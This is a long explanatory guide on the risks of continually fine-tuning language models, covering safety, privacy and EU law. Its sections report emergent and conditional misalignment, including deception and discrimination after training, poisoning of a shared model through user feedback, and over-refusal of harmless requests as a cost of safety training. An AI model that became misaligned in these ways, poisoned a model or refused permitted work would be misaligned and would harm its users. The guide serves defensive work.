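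Researchers disagree about why training on bad examples can make a model misaligned. On one account, models learn villainous characters from their original training text, and bad examples strengthen the internal signals for those characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could switch misalignment on and off in open-weight models by adjusting such signals. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general "misaligned" direction that carried over from one trained model to another. In their experiments, the bad behaviour was strongest on questions that resembled the training data (the correlation between distance from that data and harm was −0.73). This looks more like ordinary overgeneralisation, so an owner checking for harm could start with questions similar to the training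 data.

### How likely is ordinary data to cause it?

Training on good answers seems to carry little risk. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained their models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and saw almost no increase in bad behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report similar results for Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. After training on bad legal, medical or security advice, the model gave misaligned answers to between 20% and 26% of general questions. After training on good advice in the same fields, the rate was 0.3% or less. For code, the rate was 4.0% with flawed examples and 1.3% with sound ones.

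A few mistakes in the data are probably tolerable. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was wrong, though an internal signal linked to it was already active at 5%. Few firms have records that bad, but some have records that repeat the same kind of error. A sales department's emails might overstate the product in every second message, and nobody there would consider them harmful data.

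Training for too long adds to the risk. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that, in 12 open-weight models, the broad misbehaviour appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. When models were trained on medical data, stopping early kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases.

The form of the data also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but training them on synthetic questions and answers made from the same pages did. Owners often turn documents into questions and answers because models learn facts better that way. An insurer that does this with its fraud reports should read a sample of the generated questions and answers.

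Training on odd but harmless data has sometimes produced misaligned answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. It cautions that such figures may reflect a general weakening of safety habits or ability rather than a newly acquired bad character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the whole effect depended on seemingly minor features of the training data. If a firm's records are mostly correct and ordinary in tone, a model trained on them seems more likely to lose some refusals than to acquire a bad character.

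### Bad feedback and bad notes

A model that learns from use can also learn from people who mean harm. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons, could change a shared model for everybody. The changes included invented facts, false financial news and less secure code. Careless feedback could do the same on a smaller scale, for example if three colleagues in one week thank an expenses assistant for approving dinners it should have rejected.

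A false line in a memory file affects only the conversations that load it, and somebody can delete it. False feedback trained into the weights affects every user of that version, and the firm has to notice the resulting behaviour and guess its source before it can undo the damage. If the firm records who gave each piece of feedback, it can remove one person's contributions and retrain. It can also limit how much any one person adds to a batch, and prevent the agent from editing training data or starting a training run.

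Formal guarantees are a long way off. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates how well a learning system withstands an attacker who adapts to each update, but its test on human feedback used a simple scoring formula on top of a small language model, which is much simpler than an assistant's full set of weights.

Storing notes about a user can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with a memory of their user complied with more harmful requests in most categories than agents without one, even though nobody had planted anything in the notes. Detailed records of past conversations increased compliance the most, and short abstract notes increased it the least. A model that keeps such notes therefore needs safety tests even if its weights stay fixed.

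### What do the remedies cost?

The simplest remedy is replay with safety examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 training examples for each task; 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. In a second version, they used the same examples to distill from the original model. The table shows averages over three of the six task orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

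| Training | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| With safety examples | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| With distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
| With both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 7.1% | 17.3% |

The models learned their tasks about equally well in every version. For Mistral, the final code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1. The drawback of safety examples was needless refusals, which a firm would notice when its fraud team couldn't get an answer. Distillation had almost no drawbacks and returned each model's safety behaviour roughly to its starting point. That suits an owner whose base model was well behaved, but it doesn't help much with Mistral, which answered half of the harmful requests to begin with.

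A small number of stored safety examples may be enough to preserve a model's safety behaviour during later training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on school mathematics. Its rate of harmful answers rose to 66.0%. Distillation on 250 stored safety examples held the rate to 0.5%, though the mathematics score was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the rate was 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 76.7% without them. But the model also became more cautious in this experiment, refusing 14.4% of harmless requests with 250 examples, perhaps because the stored examples were all refusals.

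Limiting the size of the update gives less dependable results. EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, left harmful answers at 44.8% in the mathematics runs, and in the coding runs it cut the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Kaczér and colleagues tried a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. It reduced misaligned answers after training on bad legal advice from 25.3% to 2.2%. But it also stopped the model from learning a made-up arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, with scores of 1% or less, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. A new expense limit that contradicts the model's high-confidence predictions might be similarly hard to teach. The penalty did not hurt reading comprehension in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew.

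*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) blocks only the part of each update that would disturb the weight changes most important for safety, and retrains the model briefly on safety examples if a test shows a decline. After medical, legal and programming updates, Llama-2-7B kept a combined safety score of 85.2, compared with 43.6 after ordinary training. The method lowered performance on the new tasks by 1.3 points. The starting safety score of 91.4 looks high for such an old model, because a truthfulness test makes up a third of the score and the model would have needed at least 74% on it.

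Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results against emergent misalignment by adding 5% of general chat data to the training set. They chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. With bad legal advice as the training data, this cut misaligned answers to 0.8%, and the model could still learn the made-up arithmetic. Few owners will want to train misaligned models just to choose data. A simpler version, which used randomly chosen questions answered by the original model, cut the rate to 1.3% with bad legal advice but only to 4.9% with bad medical advice. Thinking Machines used nearly the same method to protect chat ability, so one set of extra examples might serve both purposes.

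Owners who prefer to keep safety training separate could train a second adapter only on refusals, as *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes. The paper found little loss of general ability. Owners can train new safety adapters as testers discover new failures. They would have to test the safety adapter together with their own adapter, because adapters that work well alone can interfere with each other when combined.

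### Testing before release

Checking the data before training helps only a little so far. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts from a dataset which kinds of misbehaviour training on it will cause. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Removing the examples it flagged usually made models better behaved on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

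The trained model still needs its own safety test. The owner can run public sets of harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them, through both the base model and the new version, then have another model grade the answers and compare the results. Testing about 300 harmful requests gives a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that affects 1% of such requests.

One overall score isn't enough to show whether training has weakened a model's safety behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had identical scores on the eight questions most researchers use. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of bad behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced a score of zero on those eight questions but increased discrimination.

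Mixing in harmless data can also hide a problem from a general test. In Dubiński, Betley and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mix of flawed code and helpful chat could still misbehave when a question contained particular cues. Some test questions should therefore look like the firm's real work, with its usual instructions, document formats and subjects. For the expenses assistant, that means asking for the fake receipt in the same form employees use for genuine claims.

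## Can private data leak from updated weights, and can it be removed?

An insurer that runs and trains a model on its own server doesn't have to send its claims files to an outside company. But training on those files can make the model repeat parts of them to anyone allowed to use it, so a trainee in marketing could learn a claimant's diagnosis. Running the model locally without training it on the files would still keep them away from outside companies, and would avoid this kind of leak.

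### Memorisation and membership inference

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it from the weights alone. For example, given the start of a claims file, the model might continue with the claimant's real address. Rare details are especially at risk. A model can predict most words in a claim from the words around them, but it can't predict a policy number this way, so training can lower the loss on the number only by storing it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuned models revealed personal details more often than their base models did. It also describes attacks that push a chat model out of its usual style of answering and increase leakage by orders of magnitude. A refusal to give an address is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

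An attacker uses membership inference to test only whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose the attacker already has a claimant's file and can measure each model's loss on it. The base model's loss is 3.0 per token and the adapted model's is 1.8. On similar files that the firm never used, the loss falls only from 3.0 to 2.6. The larger drop on the claimant's file suggests that the firm trained on it. The comparison is easy with an open-weight model because anyone can download the base model.

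*LoRA-Leak* (2025) ran 15 such attacks, five of which used the base model for comparison, on three language models adapted with LoRA. Even under cautious training settings, the AUC was 0.775. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack scores the training record higher 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That wouldn't prove much about one person, but it could still do harm if the training data were, say, the fraud team's open investigations, because being in the dataset would mean being part of an investigation.

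Fine-tuned models are more exposed than pretrained ones, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), because fine-tuning uses far less data and often repeats it several times. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA memorised much less than fully fine-tuned ones and copied almost nothing. This is compatible with the 0.775, because a record can leave a detectable trace in the loss even if the model can't reproduce it. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation in Llama 2 rose with the LoRA adapter's rank and then levelled off.

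An owner who trains a model to know what is in her documents will probably see more leakage than these LoRA results suggest. The methods that made models retain facts, by training on hundreds of restatements of each document, would also make them retain a home address. She can test for this by adding a few invented claimants with random policy numbers to the training data, then trying to extract the numbers from the trained model.

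### Who may read what the model has learned?

Firms restrict which files each employee can read. With retrieval, software can check an employee's permissions before it puts a document in the context window, and the model can't repeat a document it never received. If an employee moves from claims to marketing, the software can withhold claims files starting with her next question. This works only if the firm has set permissions correctly, and many shared drives have errors in theirs.

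Weights have no such check. Once a model has trained on 50,000 documents, everyone who uses it gets answers from the same weights. An instruction not to discuss salaries helps only as long as the model follows it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) therefore proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read everything it trained on. For retrieval, it likewise requires that everyone who receives an answer have permission to read its sources. If the expenses assistant had trained on a dozen memos about planned redundancies, the training rule would bar nearly everyone from using it.

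Separate adapters for each team avoid some of this, and one server can hold thousands of them. But permissions overlap. With ten confidential collections, there are 1,023 combinations that a person might have permission to read, and combining adapters when a request arrives works badly. *Permit* (2026) concludes that separate modules are hard to scale to fine-grained permissions, and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that splitting a model this way fragments what the variants could share. Moving a document from open to confidential also requires retraining every adapter trained on it.

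*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) ties each adapter to a secret key in the prompt. In tests on Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2, the models performed normally with the correct key and leaked far fewer personal details with a wrong or missing one. But the key controls only which adapter is used, so a legal adapter trained on one lawyer's private correspondence would still expose it to every colleague with the key.

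A simpler approach is to train only on material that every user may read, such as house style and general procedures, and use retrieval for confidential files.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the whole training procedure, including its random choices. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

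$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, including a particular claim in the data makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is 2,981, which is a very weak formal guarantee. Nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again, as repeated training does. The simplest way to calculate the total privacy loss is to add the $\varepsilon$ values from each round of training. A firm that retrains every month on the same claims with $\varepsilon = 2$ reaches 24 after a year, though more careful accounting gives a lower total.

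If the guarantee covers single records and one claimant appears in 30 of them, the $\varepsilon$ that applies to her is 30 times the $\varepsilon$ for one record. To make the guarantee cover each person, the firm has to group the records by person before training.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes the gradient step. As *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes, it shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a limit and then adds random noise. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the step uses

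$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

where $C$ is the limit on length, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $z$ holds one random number for every trained weight.

This formula shows why private training is harder with small datasets. With a batch of 32, the examples can contribute a combined length of at most $32C$. With $\sigma = 1$ and the 44 million weights of a rank-16 adapter, the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{44{,}000{,}000}\,C \approx 6{,}600C$. Training can still work, because noise in random directions partly cancels out over many steps while the useful direction repeats. A batch of 4,096 would make the maximum contribution 128 times larger relative to the noise, but an insurer with 2,000 claims can't fill one, and training on the same claims at every step uses up the privacy budget faster. *The Privacy-Hallucination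 Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also notes that private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and very large batches.

Training fewer weights reduces the noise. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) tested an adapter with 65,600 weights, for which the noise would be about $256C$. The adapter predicted company emails and news text better than ordinary LoRA at every privacy level tested. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adjusted the clipping and noise during training, and improved performance on later tasks by 5.6% on average over other private methods. These gains recover part of the loss, but *DP-SelFT* still describes the gap from ordinary training as often substantial, so a firm should measure it on its own held-out questions before relying on the method.

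Private training also has a limit that no better algorithm can remove. It makes the model behave nearly the same with or without any one record, so the model can't learn something that only one record contains. That makes it unsuitable for teaching a model one client's contract terms. It suits the insurance adjuster much better, because a habit that appears across 20,000 decisions doesn't depend on any one of them.

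### Deleting a person's data

Suppose a claimant asks the insurer to delete her data. In a document store, the firm deletes her files and their index entries. With trained weights, it can retrain from the base model without her records. To remove their influence completely, it must also check generated restatements, replay examples and saved answers from the old model, which may repeat her details. Old adapters and backups also contain them. A firm that retrains every month can leave her records out of the next run and, if the case is urgent, withdraw the current adapter until then.

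Removing a person's data is easiest if an adapter was trained only on that data, because the firm can delete the adapter without changing anything else. This works for personal assistants but not for an insurer whose model learns from thousands of claimants together.

A compromise is to split the training data and train a separate sub-model on each part. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, describes this as a method of exact unlearning. With 20 equal parts, the firm can remove one claimant's data by retraining one sub-model, which is about 5% of the work of retraining them all. But each sub-model learns from only a twentieth of the claims, and the firm has to combine their answers.

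Approximate unlearning tries to remove information without retraining the model from scratch. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the training step so that the loss on the unwanted text goes up. Other methods add training on the data to keep, or teach the model to answer that it doesn't know. All of them can make the model stop producing the information in ordinary use, but most of the evidence suggests that the information remains in the weights.

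A survey of unlearning for language models, also titled *SoK* (2025), reports that one attack recovered 54% of supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompt, without access to the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also recovered knowledge without changing the weights, by emphasising key words in the question. This recovered about twice as much as sampling many answers to the unmodified question.

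Further training can quickly restore facts that a model has unlearned. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 models that had unlearned invented facts by three common methods rapidly regained them when trained on those facts again. A newer method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model that had never seen the facts. Before such retraining, the method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.01 on one test of remaining knowledge, where lower is better and gradient ascent scored 1.34. One more pass of training on the forgotten data undid some of its unlearning too.

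Training on harmless data can bring back information that a model was made to forget. The unlearning survey cites studies in which small training runs on related data had this effect. This is a concern for owners because a model that keeps learning goes through such runs all the time, so a record that it seemed to have lost in March might return with the April update. The result fits the finding by O'Neill and colleagues that their model kept traces of facts it could no longer state.

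*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that retraining can undo unlearning because existing methods mostly change the strongest directions in the model's internal signals, and those changes are easily reversed. Changes to weaker directions lasted longer, so targeting them may make unlearning more durable.

Even completely removing one fact may not be enough. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) shows that a model can often infer a deleted fact from related ones it retains. If the insurer removes a claimant's diagnosis but leaves her clinic's name and her medication, the model could infer the diagnosis. Retraining has the same weakness if the firm deletes only the sentence she complained about.

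### European law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Much of what a model's owner must do under the GDPR depends on whether the trained model contains such data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set is insignificant, whether directly from the model or through queries, considering all the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

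The board treats some models as never anonymous. Its examples are a model fine-tuned to mimic someone's voice and a model designed to answer questions with personal data from its training set. An assistant trained to recall individual claims would fit the second example. An adapter that imitates a named adjuster looks close to the first, although the board's example concerns sound recordings.

Other models need a case-by-case assessment. An authority may ask for less resistance to attack from an internal model than from a public one, because fewer people can access it, but the firm still has to consider unintended disclosure. The measures that the board counts in a firm's favour include differential privacy and tests for membership inference and for repetition of training text. If the firm can't document effective measures, the authority may find that the firm has broken its duty to show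 compliance.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, for example when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on or when the firm no longer needs the data. Exceptions include legal duties to keep records. The firm normally has one month to respond. If its model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself. If not, a valid request can reach the weights as well as the files, and a method that only hides the information from ordinary questions would be a risky answer. An insurer that must keep a claims file for legal reasons may also struggle to use the same reason for keeping it in a chatbot. (The firm with the Leeds office comes under Britain's own version of the GDPR, which has a similar right. Someone who trains a model at home for purely personal use is generally exempt.)

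The rules may change. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Separately, the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* on 22 October 2026 that the member states want to keep the present definition of personal data and clarify the legal grounds for AI training. Parliament had not yet settled its position. On 19 November, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers to protect citizens' rights in the proposal (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

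Under the EU AI Act, an owner who modifies a general-purpose model can take on the duties of its provider. The European Commission published its interpretation of the rules on 18 July 2025 in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

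Very few owners will come near this threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. One pass over EntiGraph's 455 million tokens takes $2.2 \times 10^{19}$, so a firm could repeat it every month for about 900 years before reaching the threshold. Thomson Reuters' continued pre-training, with 200 billion tokens and 17 billion active weights, took roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$, which is below even the lower fallback. Its reinforcement learning used even more chip time and might have taken the total past the fallback, but probably nowhere near a third of the original training.

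A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments that Parliament and the member states approved in June 2026 keep the Act's main provisions. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so an owner far below the threshold still has to respond to the claimant who wants her data deleted.
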